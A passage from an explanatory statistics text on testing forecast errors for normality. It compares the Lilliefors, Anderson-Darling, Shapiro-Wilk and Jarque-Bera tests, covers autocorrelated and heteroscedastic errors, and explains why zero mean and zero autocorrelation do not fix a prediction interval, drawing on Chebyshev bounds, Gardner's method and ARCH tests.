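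3. Compute D between the standardised values and the standard normal curve.
4. Repeat this many times and sort the resulting values of D. The value that 5% of them exceed is the 5% critical value.

The tester has to re-estimate the parameters for every simulated sample, because fitting the curve to a sample makes D smaller. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, warn against simulating samples from the fitted normal distribution and comparing them all with that same fitted curve, which only reproduces the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov table.

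The simulations use only standard normal values, but the table works for normal errors with any mean μ and standard deviation σ. We can write such errors as e = μ + σz, where the z values are standard normal. The average of the errors is then μ + σz̄, and their standard deviation is σ times that of the z values, s_z. Standardising gives

(e − ē)/s = (μ + σz − μ − σz̄)/(σs_z) = (z − z̄)/s_z.

Both μ and σ cancel, so D is the same as it would be for the z values. The tester does not need to know either one.

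The table applies only to the normal distribution, because the limits depend on which family of distributions is fitted. Stephens's large-sample 5% limit is 0.895/√n for a normal distribution with estimated mean and variance, but 1.094/√n for an exponential distribution with an estimated mean. If no table exists for a family, a tester can estimate the limit by simulating samples from the fitted distribution and refitting the family to each one.

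For normal errors, Stephens gives a more accurate limit that also works in short records:

5% limit = 0.895 / (√n − 0.01 + 0.85/√n).

This is 0.192 for 20 errors and 0.089 for 100.

Lilliefors used only 1,000 samples for each n, so only about 50 simulated values of D lay above each 5% limit. The true rejection rate at such a limit has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a nominal 5% test might reject 4% or 6% of normal samples. *An Analytic Approximation to the Distribution of Lilliefors's Test Statistic for Normality* (Dallal and Wilkinson, 1986) corrected the table and derived a simple formula for p-values below 0.10. *Source code for statsmodels.stats._lilliefors* (Perktold, 2011) uses that formula and table to implement the test in the Python library statsmodels.

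Programs handle p-values above 0.10 in different ways. R switches to a second approximation, while the numerical library IMSL doesn't calculate them. In an example with 50 numbers from a telephone book, IMSL's *LILLF* reports a p-value of 0.5000, which is its code for any p-value above 0.10.

Molin and Abdi (1998), in *New Table and Numerical Approximations for Kolmogorov-Smirnov/Lilliefors/Van Soest Normality Test*, repeated the simulations with 100,000 samples for each n from 4 to 50. They also fitted a formula that gives approximate p-values over the whole range, partly because testers often need thresholds that the older tables don't include. For example, a forecaster who tests three error series can keep the overall false alarm rate to at most 5% by testing each at 1.67%.

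Their table agrees closely with Stephens's formula, but their written definition of D contains a mistake that can reverse a result. It compares the share after each step with the height of the curve at the previous error, when it should compare the share before each step with the height of the curve at the same error. Abdi and Molin (2007) repeat the mistake in *Lilliefors/Van Soest's test of normality*, in a worked example with 20 residuals. They get D = 0.250, above the limit of 0.192, and conclude that the residuals are not normal. The correct value is 0.149, so the residuals pass.

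### One hundred errors with D = 0.11

Suppose a forecaster standardises 100 errors using the mean and standard deviation estimated from those same errors, and finds D = 0.11. Because of that estimation, the Lilliefors test is the right one to use. Its limit is 0.089, so the errors fail, with a p-value of about 0.5%. The ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would wrongly pass them, because its limit is 0.136 and it gives a p-value of about 17%.

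Whelan (2018), in *Statistics of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Type*, gives an almost identical case. A set of 100 values with a few large outliers had D = 0.112. Whelan simulated 100,000 normal samples and standardised each one. Only 342 had a larger D, which gives a p-value of 0.0034.

The largest gap in Whelan's data was in the middle of the distribution rather than near the outliers, which had raised the standard deviation to 1.85 and made the fitted curve too flat for most of the values. When Whelan refitted the curve using the median and the spread of the middle half of the data, the estimated standard deviation fell to 1.29 and D fell to 0.054. D was larger in 68% of the simulated samples, but this is not a valid p-value because Whelan had standardised those samples with their means and standard deviations. The simulation has to use the same fitting method as the test.

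Outliers affect D mainly in this indirect way. In the tails, the staircase and the curve are both close to 0 or both close to 1, so the gap between them cannot be large. If the normal curve puts 2.5% of errors below some value but 7.5% actually fall there, the gap is only 0.05, well under the limit of 0.089 for 100 errors. But a 95% prediction interval based on that curve would miss three times as often on that side as intended.

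Rounding can make normally distributed errors fail the test. Suppose a bakery's errors are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 loaves, but the bakery records them in whole loaves. About 20% of the recorded errors are then exactly 0. At zero, the staircase jumps from about 0.40 to 0.60 while the normal curve is at 0.50, which leaves a gap of 0.10 on each side. This gap alone exceeds the Lilliefors limit for 100 errors. With a standard deviation of 20 loaves, the gap is only 0.01. IMSL's routine prints a warning when it finds tied values. A tester can allow for rounding by rounding the simulated samples in the same way.

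### Fixing the mean at zero

A forecaster may assume that the expected error is zero and estimate only the variance, using the average squared error. The correct limit is then much closer to the ordinary one than to Lilliefors's. The table shows the 5% limits depending on which parameters the tester estimates from the errors.

| Estimated from the errors | Large-sample limit | Limit for 100 errors | Result if D = 0.11 |
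|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.36/√n | 0.136 | Pass |
| Variance only | 1.33/√n | 0.132 | Pass |
| Mean and variance | 0.895/√n | 0.089 | Fail |

Estimating the variance makes little difference because changing the standard deviation makes the normal distribution function steeper or flatter but leaves its height at the centre at one half. Changing the standard deviation therefore can't close a gap in the middle, where the largest gaps usually occur. One standard deviation from the centre, estimating the variance reduces the variance of the gap by about 22%.

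With the mean fixed at zero, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for bias as well as normality. If the errors are normal but have a bias of 0.3 standard deviations, the largest gap between their true distribution and a normal distribution centred on zero is about 0.12. With enough data, the test will reject even though the errors have a normal shape. To check only the shape, a forecaster can estimate the mean and use the Lilliefors limit.

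For 100 residuals from a regression with an intercept and a few explanatory variables, the Lilliefors limit of 0.089 is a better guide than 0.132, the limit for a known mean. Fitting an intercept makes the residuals average zero, so the tester has in effect estimated their mean, and 0.132 would be far too lenient. Stephens, however, suggests regression as a setting in which the mean is known to be zero.

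## What does passing or failing a normality test show?

A forecaster who tests for normality usually wants to know whether 1.96 is the right multiplier for a 95% interval. That depends on the tails of the distribution, but the Lilliefors test is most sensitive near the centre. Its statistic D treats gaps of equal height the same everywhere, although chance gaps are larger in the middle. With 100 errors and a normal curve fixed in advance, a gap of 0.05 is one standard deviation in the middle but more than three at the curve's 2.5% point.

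### Other ways to check for normality

To make a normal quantile plot, the forecaster sorts the errors and plots each against the value expected at that rank in a normal sample. Normal errors lie close to a straight line. Heavy tails bend the plot below the line at the left end and above it at the right.

The Shapiro-Wilk test measures how straight the normal Q-Q plot is, as *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) explains. Its statistic W has a maximum of 1, and low values are evidence against normality.

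The Anderson-Darling test divides each squared gap between the staircase and the normal curve by F(1 − F), where F is the height of the curve, and then averages the results. A gap at the 2.5% point therefore counts about ten times as much as an equal gap in the middle.

The Jarque-Bera test uses two summary measures of the standardised errors. Skewness is their average cube, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, and kurtosis is their average fourth power, which is 3 for a normal one. If S is the sample skewness and K the sample kurtosis, then

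JB = (n/6) × (S² + (K − 3)²/4).

In large samples of normal errors, the Jarque–Bera statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the 5% limit is 5.99. If the skewness is zero, the test rejects normality when the kurtosis differs from 3 by more than about 12/√n, which is 1.2 for 100 errors. *Testing for Normality with Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this limit is unreliable in small and medium samples, because the distribution of the sample kurtosis approaches normality slowly. Simulated limits are a better choice when there are few errors.

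### How often the tests detect non-normal errors

van Zyl (2013), in *A goodness-of-fit test based on the empirical characteristic function*, simulated thousands of samples from several symmetric distributions and applied 5% tests. The table gives the percentage of samples that each test rejected. Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal, and the tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. In the mixture, each error is normal but has an equal chance of a standard deviation of 1 or 2.

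| True distribution | Errors | Lilliefors | Anderson-Darling | Shapiro-Wilk | Jarque-Bera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 50 | 31 | 43 | 48 | 55 |
| | 100 | 49 | 65 | 72 | 78 |
| | 250 | 84 | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| | 100 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
| | 250 | 18 | 28 | 41 | 52 |
| Mixture of two normals | 50 | 13 | 19 | 20 | 26 |
| | 100 | 21 | 33 | 33 | 42 |
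| | 250 | 46 | 67 | 64 | 72 |
| Uniform | 50 | 26 | 58 | 58 | 1 |
| | 100 | 59 | 95 | 99 | 74 |
| | 250 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Lilliefors test has the lowest power in almost every row. It rejected normality for only about half of the samples of 1,000 errors drawn from a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, while the Jarque-Bera test rejected it for 94%. *When Normality Tests Detect Equilibrium Distributions of Finite N-Body Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a physics problem. The Jarque-Bera and Shapiro-Wilk tests had at least 90% power with about 1,000 observations, while tests based on the distribution function, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling, needed far more observations to reach that power.

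However, the Jarque-Bera test can miss a uniform distribution, which has no tails and a kurtosis of 1.8. With 50 errors, that kurtosis gives a statistic of only about 3. The test can also miss any non-normal distribution with a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. It is still a better choice than Lilliefors for forecast errors, where heavy tails are the main worry.

### A pass with few errors and a rejection with many

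Tatoy and Ceballos (2019), in *Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Cases in the Philippines*, fitted a seasonal model to monthly case numbers and compared its one-step forecasts for 2017 and 2018 with the actual counts. A Shapiro-Wilk test on the 24 errors gave a W of 0.976 and a p-value of 0.82. They concluded that the errors behave like Gaussian white noise, and gave a 95% interval for each month of 2019, such as 830 to 1,103 cases for January.

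The p-value doesn't mean that the errors have an 82% chance of being normal. In van Zyl's simulations, the Shapiro-Wilk test detected the mixture of two normals in only 16% of samples of 30 errors, so passing the test with 24 errors is very weak evidence against such a distribution.

The "white noise" part of the conclusion is also doubtful. The autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation plots both had a significant spike at lag 1, but Tatoy and Ceballos discounted it because most of the other values were inside the band. For 24 errors, the usual band is ±0.40. If the true lag-1 autocorrelation were that large, correcting for it would remove 16% of the error variance.

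Attolico (2025) gives a more recent example in *Opening the Black Box*, a thesis on estimating Singapore's current economic growth before the official figures appear. Three combined forecasts each had 26 quarterly errors, from a period that includes the pandemic. The Shapiro-Wilk p-values were 0.07, 0.37 and 0.07, and Attolico describes the errors as approximately normal. With so few errors, the two p-values of 0.07 are better read as a mild warning.

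With thousands of errors, the tests reject normality for departures that make no practical difference. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, gives the example of the heights of 15,494 women, which look normal but fail the tests because tiny departures are detectable in so large a sample. With 10,000 symmetric forecast errors, the Jarque-Bera test rejects normality once the sample kurtosis exceeds 3.12. A Student's t distribution with that kurtosis would raise the multiplier for a 95% prediction interval only from 1.96 to about 1.97.

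A 95% interval can still be accurate when errors are far from normal. If they follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, 5.0% of outcomes fall outside ±1.96 standard deviations, as intended, but 2.2% fall outside the corresponding 99% range instead of 1%. After a test rejects normality, the forecaster should therefore look at the quantile plot and count how many past errors fell outside the range they plan to use.

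### Errors that depend on one another

The critical values of all these tests come from independent normal draws. In *A Neural Network-Based Approach to Normality Testing for Dependent Data*, Kim, Genton and colleagues (2023) simulated normal data on a 60-by-60 spatial grid. As they increased the correlation between neighbouring values, the Lilliefors, Anderson-Darling, Shapiro-Wilk and Jarque-Bera tests rejected normality more often, although the data were still normal. With perfect correlation, every value in a sample would be the same, and the sample would contain no information about the shape of the distribution.

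For a normal time series, the size of the problem depends on the autocorrelations. In large samples,

variance of the skewness ≈ (6/n) × (1 + 2ρ_1³ + 2ρ_2³ + …)

variance of the kurtosis ≈ (24/n) × (1 + 2ρ_1⁴ + 2ρ_2⁴ + …).

The variance of the average error has a similar bracket, but with the autocorrelations instead of their cubes or fourth powers. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so moderate autocorrelation harms the Jarque-Bera test much less than it harms the t-test for bias. For an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, the brackets with cubes and fourth powers are 1.29 and 1.13, and the 5% Jarque-Bera test rejects normal errors about 8% of the time in large samples. With a coefficient of 0.9, the brackets are 6.4 and 4.8, and the test rejects normal errors about 58% of the time.

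For the optimal two-step errors from the earlier example, which have an autocorrelation of 0.4 at lag 1 only, the bracketed terms are 1.13 and 1.05, so the ordinary test is nearly right. The test is most likely to mislead when errors are persistent, such as those of forecasts of annual inflation made every month.

Autocorrelation also makes non-normality harder to detect. In an autoregression, each error is a weighted sum of many past disturbances, and sums tend to look more normal than their parts. If the coefficient is φ, the amount by which the kurtosis exceeds 3 is multiplied by (1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²). Disturbances with a kurtosis of 6 produce errors with a kurtosis of 4.8 when φ = 0.5 and 3.7 when φ = 0.8.

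### Vávra's test for dependent errors

In *Testing for Normality with Applications*, a working paper of the National Bank of Slovakia, Vávra (2015) keeps the Anderson-Darling statistic but finds its critical value with a four-step procedure that simulates normal series with the same autocorrelation as the errors.

1. Fit an autoregression to the errors, choosing its order with a standard criterion that penalises extra coefficients.
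2. Draw new disturbances from a normal distribution with the variance of the autoregression's residuals, and feed them through the fitted autoregression to create an artificial error series of the same length.
3. Standardise the artificial series and compute its Anderson-Darling statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and read off the 5% critical value, as for Lilliefors's table.

Vávra tried this on 1,000 simulated series from each of several first-order autoregressions and compared it with Bai and Ng's test, which adapts the Jarque-Bera test to dependent data. The table gives the percentage of series for which each test rejected normality at the 5% level. The heavy-tailed disturbances are symmetric with a kurtosis of 6, and the skewed ones have a skewness of 1.5 and a kurtosis of 7.5.

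| Coefficient | Errors | Vávra, normal | Vávra, heavy tails | Bai-Ng, heavy tails | Vávra, skewed | Bai-Ng, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 48 | 6 | 97 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 23 | 1 | 81 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 500 | 6 | 99 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 4 | 78 | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 5 | 17 | 2 | 80 | 46 |

Vávra's test keeps the false rejection rate close to 5% and is much more powerful than Bai and Ng's. But when the errors are persistent, it has little power to detect heavy tails, even with 500 errors.

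Alonzo Matamoros and Nieto-Reyes (2020), in *An R Package for Normality in Stationary Processes*, tested a version of the bootstrap test that Vávra published with Psaradakis. With coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4, it rejected normality in 3.8% to 6.4% of normal series. They also tested Lobato and Velasco's correction of the Jarque-Bera test, which estimates the two brackets above. This simpler test detected non-normality in 80% of series, and the bootstrap test in 64%, when the series had 100 values, a coefficient of 0.4 and disturbances from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

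### Errors of professional forecasters

Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, studied forecasts of four variables, one to four quarters ahead, from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The data run from 1968 to 1997 for unemployment and from 1981 to 1997 for the other three. The table gives each statistic's range across the four horizons for the errors of the average forecast. Means are in percentage points.

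| Variable | Errors per horizon | Mean | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 66 | −1.01 to −0.57 | −1.54 to −1.39 | 7.6 to 8.1 |
| GDP growth | 66 | −0.12 to 0.08 | −0.34 to −0.28 | 4.5 to 5.2 |
| Three-month interest rate | 66 | −0.63 to −0.08 | −1.19 to −0.23 | 2.7 to 6.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 112 to 117 | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.70 to 1.16 | 4.2 to 5.2 |

In 14 of the 16 series, the kurtosis was significantly above 3 at the 5% level. The exceptions were the interest rate forecasts three and four quarters ahead. Individual forecasters with at least 30 forecasts had similar errors. Harvey and Newbold conclude that the usual assumption of normal errors is untenable and recommend a t distribution with few degrees of freedom for prediction intervals.

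The inflation forecasts were also biased. Harvey and Newbold define an error as the outcome minus the forecast, so the negative mean errors show that the forecasts were too high on average, although they call this underprediction. The mean error one quarter ahead is 2.6 ordinary standard errors below zero, but allowing for autocorrelation could reduce that to about 1.9. Four quarters ahead, the figure is 4.4, but the forecast errors overlap more at that horizon.

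Vávra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, objects that Harvey and Newbold took their critical values from simulated independent series, while real forecast errors are autocorrelated. The objection is right in principle but matters little for the one-quarter errors. Harvey and Newbold found that a first-order moving average was enough to describe those errors for all four variables. Such a series cannot have an autocorrelation above 0.5, so the standard deviation of its kurtosis rises by at most about 6%, which is too little to account for a kurtosis of 8.

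Vávra's own study covers the average forecasts of GDP growth and inflation that the firm Consensus Economics collected for the G7 countries between late 1994 and 2015. Forecasting one to six quarters ahead gives 84 series of 84 errors each. The test simulates critical values as before, but averages the squared gaps without extra weight on the tails. At the 10% level, it rejected normality in 22 of the 42 series for GDP growth and 11 of the 42 for inflation. If all the errors were normal, we would expect about four rejections in each group. One quarter ahead, it rejected normality in five of the seven countries for inflation and in none for GDP growth.

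These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The 84 results are far from independent, because errors at neighbouring horizons share many of the same surprises. The published p-values for France and Italy are also almost identical at every horizon for both variables, which would be unlikely if they came from separate data.

Vávra also tested for symmetry and rejected it in only two of the GDP series and four of the inflation series. Vávra concludes that symmetry is a reasonable assumption and that heavy tails cause most of the rejections of normality. But in Vávra's simulations with 100 errors and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, the symmetry test detected skewed disturbances in only 19% to 35% of series. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of symmetry, especially since Harvey and Newbold found marked skewness in US inflation and unemployment errors.

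In the earlier paper, Vávra draws a similarly strong conclusion from passes. Vávra tested 86 errors in the National Bank of Slovakia's inflation forecasts at each horizon from one to twelve months. The test rejected normality only at one month (p = 0.04), and Vávra took the results as evidence against the bank's asymmetric prediction intervals. But the errors' lag-1 autocorrelation rose from 0.59 at one month to 0.97 at twelve. The test already had little power in the simulations with a coefficient of 0.8, so passing it at the longer horizons shows almost nothing about the shape of the distribution.

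### Normal errors with a changing variance

A normality test can reject a set of errors for heavy tails even when each error came from a normal distribution. In van Zyl's mixture, half the errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and half from one with a standard deviation of 2. The overall variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the overall fourth moment, found as in the earlier ARCH example, is 3 × (1 + 16)/2 = 25.5, so the kurtosis is 25.5/2.5² = 4.08. Most of the large errors come from the volatile half and most of the small ones from the calm half, which gives the combined histogram a high peak and heavy tails.

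The same happens when the variance depends on past errors. In the earlier ARCH process with α = 0.5, each error is normal given the past, but the kurtosis of the whole series is 9.

In *Testing normality for unconditionally heteroscedastic macroeconomic variables*, Raïssi (2017) simulated series with normal disturbances whose variance followed a rising and partly cyclical path. The ordinary 5% Jarque-Bera test rejected normality in 8.7% of series with 100 values and 19.1% with 800. The problem worsens in longer series because the excess kurtosis created by the changing variance is estimated more precisely. To correct for this, Raïssi estimates the variance at each date from the squared residuals around it, divides each residual by the resulting standard deviation and tests the scaled residuals. With critical values simulated to allow for the estimated variance path, this test rejected normality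 in 4.4% to 6.5% of series.

Raïssi then applied both tests to the residuals of a model for US inflation, using 132 quarters of data from 1983 to 2017. The p-value rose from 3.8% to 8.2%, so the test no longer rejected normality at the 5% level. The change is modest, and a p-value of 8.2% is hardly evidence that the scaled residuals are normal, but the example shows how a changing variance can affect whether a test rejects normality.

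Changing variance may explain some of the heavy tails in Harvey and Newbold's data. Their plots show larger errors in the early 1980s for most variables, and tests for ARCH were significant for some series. If the variance changes, replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from a t distribution widens every interval, including those for calm periods. The forecaster may instead need to keep 1.96 and use a different standard deviation for each period.

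## Why do zero mean and zero autocorrelation not give a prediction interval?

The ends of a 95% prediction interval are the point forecast plus the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the next error's distribution, given what the forecaster knows now. The next error should have a 2.5% chance of falling below the lower quantile and a 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper one.

Zero mean and zero autocorrelation only describe averages. When the mean and the autocorrelation at lag k are both zero, the errors average zero and so do the products of errors k steps apart. Neither property determines the quantiles of the errors, which a prediction interval requires. If every error were multiplied by ten, the mean and autocorrelations would still be zero, but the interval would have to be ten times as wide.

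The forecaster therefore also needs to estimate the size of the errors, usually by their standard deviation, σ. But the quantiles depend on the shape of the distribution too, and on whether σ applies to the next error in particular, so even the exact value of σ isn't enough.

A zero mean isn't necessary for a correct interval either. Suppose the logarithm of next month's sales is normal, centred on the logarithm of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the logarithm converts back to sales of 38 to 266. Chatfield points out that the converted interval still has a 95% chance of containing the outcome, but that the converted point forecast is biased. Mean sales are about 113, so the forecast of 100 has an expected error of +13. The conversion preserves quantiles because it keeps values in the same order, but it doesn't preserve averages.

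### What the textbook interval assumes

The table lists the assumption behind each part of the standard 95% interval, forecast ± 1.96 × σ_h, and shows whether zero mean or zero autocorrelation supports it.

| Part of the formula | Assumption | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the forecast | The expected error is zero | Zero mean |
| Equal distance on each side | Large errors are equally likely in both directions | Neither |
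| The multiplier 1.96 | The tails match those of the normal curve | Neither |
| σ_h calculated from one-step errors | One-step errors are uncorrelated | Zero autocorrelation |
| The same σ_h in every period | Past errors don't help predict the size of the next one | Neither |
| σ_h estimated from the past | Future errors will be as large as past ones | Neither |

Zero autocorrelation matters when a forecaster works out σ_h from one-step errors. In the bakery example, the two-step error is the latest one-step error plus half of the one before. For week 6 that is −2 + 0.5 × 6 = +1, as before. If one-step errors have variance σ² and are uncorrelated, the two-step error has variance σ² + 0.25σ² = 1.25σ². For exponential smoothing in general, if w is the weight on the latest outcome,

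σ_h² = (1 + (h − 1)w²) × σ².

Chatfield considers this formula reasonable if the one-step errors show no obvious autocorrelation. If the bakery's errors had a true lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5, the two-step variance would be only 0.75σ², and the formula would make the interval 29% too wide.

Chatfield also warns against the common shortcut of setting σ_h² to h × σ². The shortcut is right for a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable, but can be badly wrong for other series. For the bakery's forecasts ten weeks ahead, it would give 10σ² instead of 3.25σ², making the interval 75% too wide.

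### Equal variance, different shapes

The table compares four distributions for independent errors with mean zero and a known standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak and heavy tails. The centred exponential is a waiting time minus its average, so it has a long upper tail and no values below −1. The first three columns of figures show the share of errors inside the ranges that would hold 50%, 95% and 99% of normal errors. The last column gives the range that leaves out 2.5% of errors on each side.

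| Distribution | ±0.674 | ±1.96 | ±2.576 | Correct 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| Laplace | 61.5% | 93.7% | 97.4% | −2.12 to 2.12 |
| Centred exponential | 53.5% | 94.8% | 97.2% | −0.97 to 2.69 |
| Uniform | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | −1.65 to 1.65 |

The normal multiplier works surprisingly well for the Laplace and exponential distributions at the 95% level, but at the 99% level its intervals for both distributions miss more than two and a half times as often as intended.

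The exponential's 94.8% coverage is also misleading, because every miss is above the interval. The lower part of the interval, from −1.96 to −1, covers values that can't occur. If delivery times follow this distribution and a firm promises delivery by the upper end of its 95% interval, it expects to be late 2.5% of the time but is late 5.2% of the time.

Chatfield mentions that the econometrician Clive Granger suggested publishing 50% intervals, on the grounds that they are less sensitive to outliers and to wrong assumptions. Chatfield finds them undesirable because the outcome is as likely to fall outside as inside. The table suggests a further problem with them, which is that if the forecaster knows σ but assumes the wrong shape for the error distribution, an interval with the normal multiplier can be much further off at 50% than at 95%.

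### The worst possible shape

The nineteenth-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev proved a limit on how badly the shape can affect coverage. Suppose that a share p of the errors lie more than k standard deviations from zero. Each of them has a square greater than k²σ², so together they contribute at least p × k²σ² to the average squared error. If the mean is zero, that average is σ². Therefore

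p × k²σ² ≤ σ², so p ≤ 1/k².

For k = 1.96, at most 26% of errors can lie outside the range, so the coverage is at least 74%. To guarantee 95% coverage, 1/k² must equal 0.05, which gives k = √20, or 4.47.

The textbook 95% range can cover as few as 74% of errors, even when their mean and autocorrelations are zero. Suppose the errors are independent, and each is 0 with probability 0.74, and +2 or −2 with probability 0.13 each. Their mean and all their autocorrelations are then zero. Their standard deviation is √1.04, or 1.02, so the textbook range is ±1.999, and every error of size 2 falls just outside it.

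Such a distribution is unusual because it has three separate peaks. For distributions with a single peak, the sharper Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality limits the share outside ±kσ to 4/(9k²) when k is above about 1.63. The interval ±1.96σ then covers at least 88%, and ±2.98σ covers at least 95%.

Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, proposed using Chebyshev's multiplier, which is 4.47 for a 95% interval. Gardner fitted an exponential smoothing model to the early part of each series from the M-competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods, then multiplied the standard deviation of the model's errors within that part by 4.47 at each horizon. The table shows the share of later outcomes that fell inside the 95% intervals, averaged over all horizons.

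| Series | Chebyshev, ±4.47σ | Normal, ±1.96σ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 111 | 95.8% | 79.1% |
| – 20 annual | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| – 23 quarterly | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| – 68 monthly | 95.9% | 80.3% |
| All 1,001 | 96.4% | 78.2% |

Chebyshev's intervals came very close to 95% coverage, but the inequality doesn't explain why, because it guarantees at least 95% and most distributions would give far more. The normal intervals covered only 79%, which is too low for the shape of the distribution alone to explain. If the errors in each series had a single-peaked distribution with mean zero and the standard deviation that Gardner used, the normal intervals' coverage could not have been below 88%.

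Gardner's main explanation is that errors on new data were larger than errors in the fitting period, and Chebyshev's wide intervals made up for this. If the new errors were normal, their standard deviation would have to be about 1.56 times the estimate for the normal intervals to cover only 79% of outcomes. But Chebyshev's intervals would then have covered 99.6% of outcomes, not the observed 95.8%. Larger errors therefore don't fully explain the results. The new errors probably also had heavy tails, or grew much more in some series than in others.

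The close match to 95% is thus partly a coincidence, and Gardner acknowledges that the method may not do as well on other data. It failed on the annual series, where the models had an average of fewer than 20 observations to fit. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so coverage of 83% suggests that the means or standard deviations were wrong.

The main objection to the method is the width of its intervals. If the bakery forecasts 100 loaves and its errors have a standard deviation of 10, the normal interval runs from 80 to 120 and Chebyshev's from 55 to 145. If the errors are normal, only about one outcome in 130,000 would fall outside the wider interval. Gardner concedes that the bounds are much too wide in that case, but argues that nobody knows the true distribution. Chatfield replies that 95% intervals widened in such ways may be too wide to show much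 more than that the future is very uncertain. Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, also reports Chatfield and Yar's objection that the method often gives the same variance at every horizon, so the intervals don't widen for more distant forecasts.

### A range that is right only on average

Even the correct overall shape and standard deviation are not enough if the variance changes over time. For example, the errors could follow an ARCH(1) process in which the next error is normal with variance 0.5 + 0.5 × (last error)². The overall variance is 1 and all autocorrelations are zero, so a forecaster relying on these facts would always use ±1.96.

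| Size of last error | Variance of next error | Coverage of ±1.96 | Correct 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 99.4% | ±1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 95.0% | ±1.96 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 78.5% | ±3.10 |
| 3 | 5 | 61.9% | ±4.38 |

The fixed range is too wide after errors smaller than 1 and too narrow after larger ones, when a user is most likely to worry about the next forecast. Chebyshev's multiplier doesn't solve this, because applying it to the overall σ guarantees coverage only on average over all errors. After an error of size 5, the next error has a variance of 13, and even ±4.47 covers it only 79% of the time.

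Replacing 1.96 with the correct overall quantile doesn't solve the problem either, because coverage can still differ between calm and volatile periods. In the earlier mixture of normal errors, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with 2, the textbook range is ±3.10. If the two halves come from calm and volatile periods, this range covers 99.8% of errors in calm periods and 87.9% in volatile ones, or 93.8% overall. A forecaster who knew the overall distribution would widen the range to ±3.30 to cover 95% of errors overall, but coverage would still be 99.9% in calm periods and only 90.1% in volatile ones.

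Unconditional coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals over the whole record, while conditional coverage is the probability that an outcome falls inside its interval given what the forecaster knew at the time. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objects that most earlier work tested only unconditional coverage and assumed a constant variance even when that was clearly wrong. Across the calm and volatile periods, about 98% of the textbook range's misses would occur in the volatile ones, which a simple count of misses can't reveal.

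How much this matters depends on the user. A firm that pays a small, fixed cost for each miss may care only about the long-run total. A bank that could fail after several large losses in a row needs to know when its errors are likely to be large.

### Testing the squared errors

A forecaster can check for a changing variance by applying the usual autocorrelation tests to the squared errors. Squaring removes the signs, so if large errors tend to follow large errors, the squares are positively autocorrelated. Mahdi (2020) reports in *New Mixed Portmanteau Tests for Time Series Models* that Box, Jenkins and other statisticians noticed in the 1970s that squared residuals could be autocorrelated even when the residuals themselves were not.

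Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, introduced the ARCH model and a simple test for it:

1. Square the residuals.
2. Regress each squared residual on a constant and the previous p squared residuals.
3. Multiply the number of observations by the R² of this regression, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

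The earlier coin game, in which errors have size 1 or 3 and keep the same size with probability 0.9, shows how the test works. The squared errors are 1 or 9, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. In a long record, the regression gives

expected squared error = 1 + 0.8 × last squared error.

This is the correct conditional variance after either size of error. R² is 0.8², or 0.64, so 100 errors would typically give a statistic of about 64, compared with a 5% critical value of 3.8.

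McLeod and Li (1983), in *Diagnostic Checking ARMA Time Series Models Using Squared‐Residual Autocorrelations*, instead use the autocorrelations of the squared residuals. They show that if an ARMA model is correct and its disturbances are independent, these autocorrelations, multiplied by √n, are approximately independent standard normal variables in large samples. The Ljung-Box formula can therefore be applied to the squared residuals, with m degrees of freedom for m lags. Unlike the test on the residuals themselves, this test does not reduce the degrees of freedom to account for the model's fitted coefficients.

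Mahdi writes that the Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box tests fail to detect ARCH. Clustering did make them reject more often in the earlier simulations, but a tester would interpret such a rejection as autocorrelation and might try to correct the point forecast.

The tests on squares can miss clustering, because squaring makes heavy tails even heavier and a few enormous values can hide clustering among the rest. This may be why Burns's rank test rejected a model of S&P 500 returns that the ordinary test on the squares did not reject. A rejection also doesn't identify the cause, since long calm and volatile periods produce autocorrelated squares even if past errors have no effect on later ones. Engle acknowledges that an apparent ARCH effect may come from a missing variable or a structural change, and that finding the real cause would be better.

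### British inflation, 1958–1977

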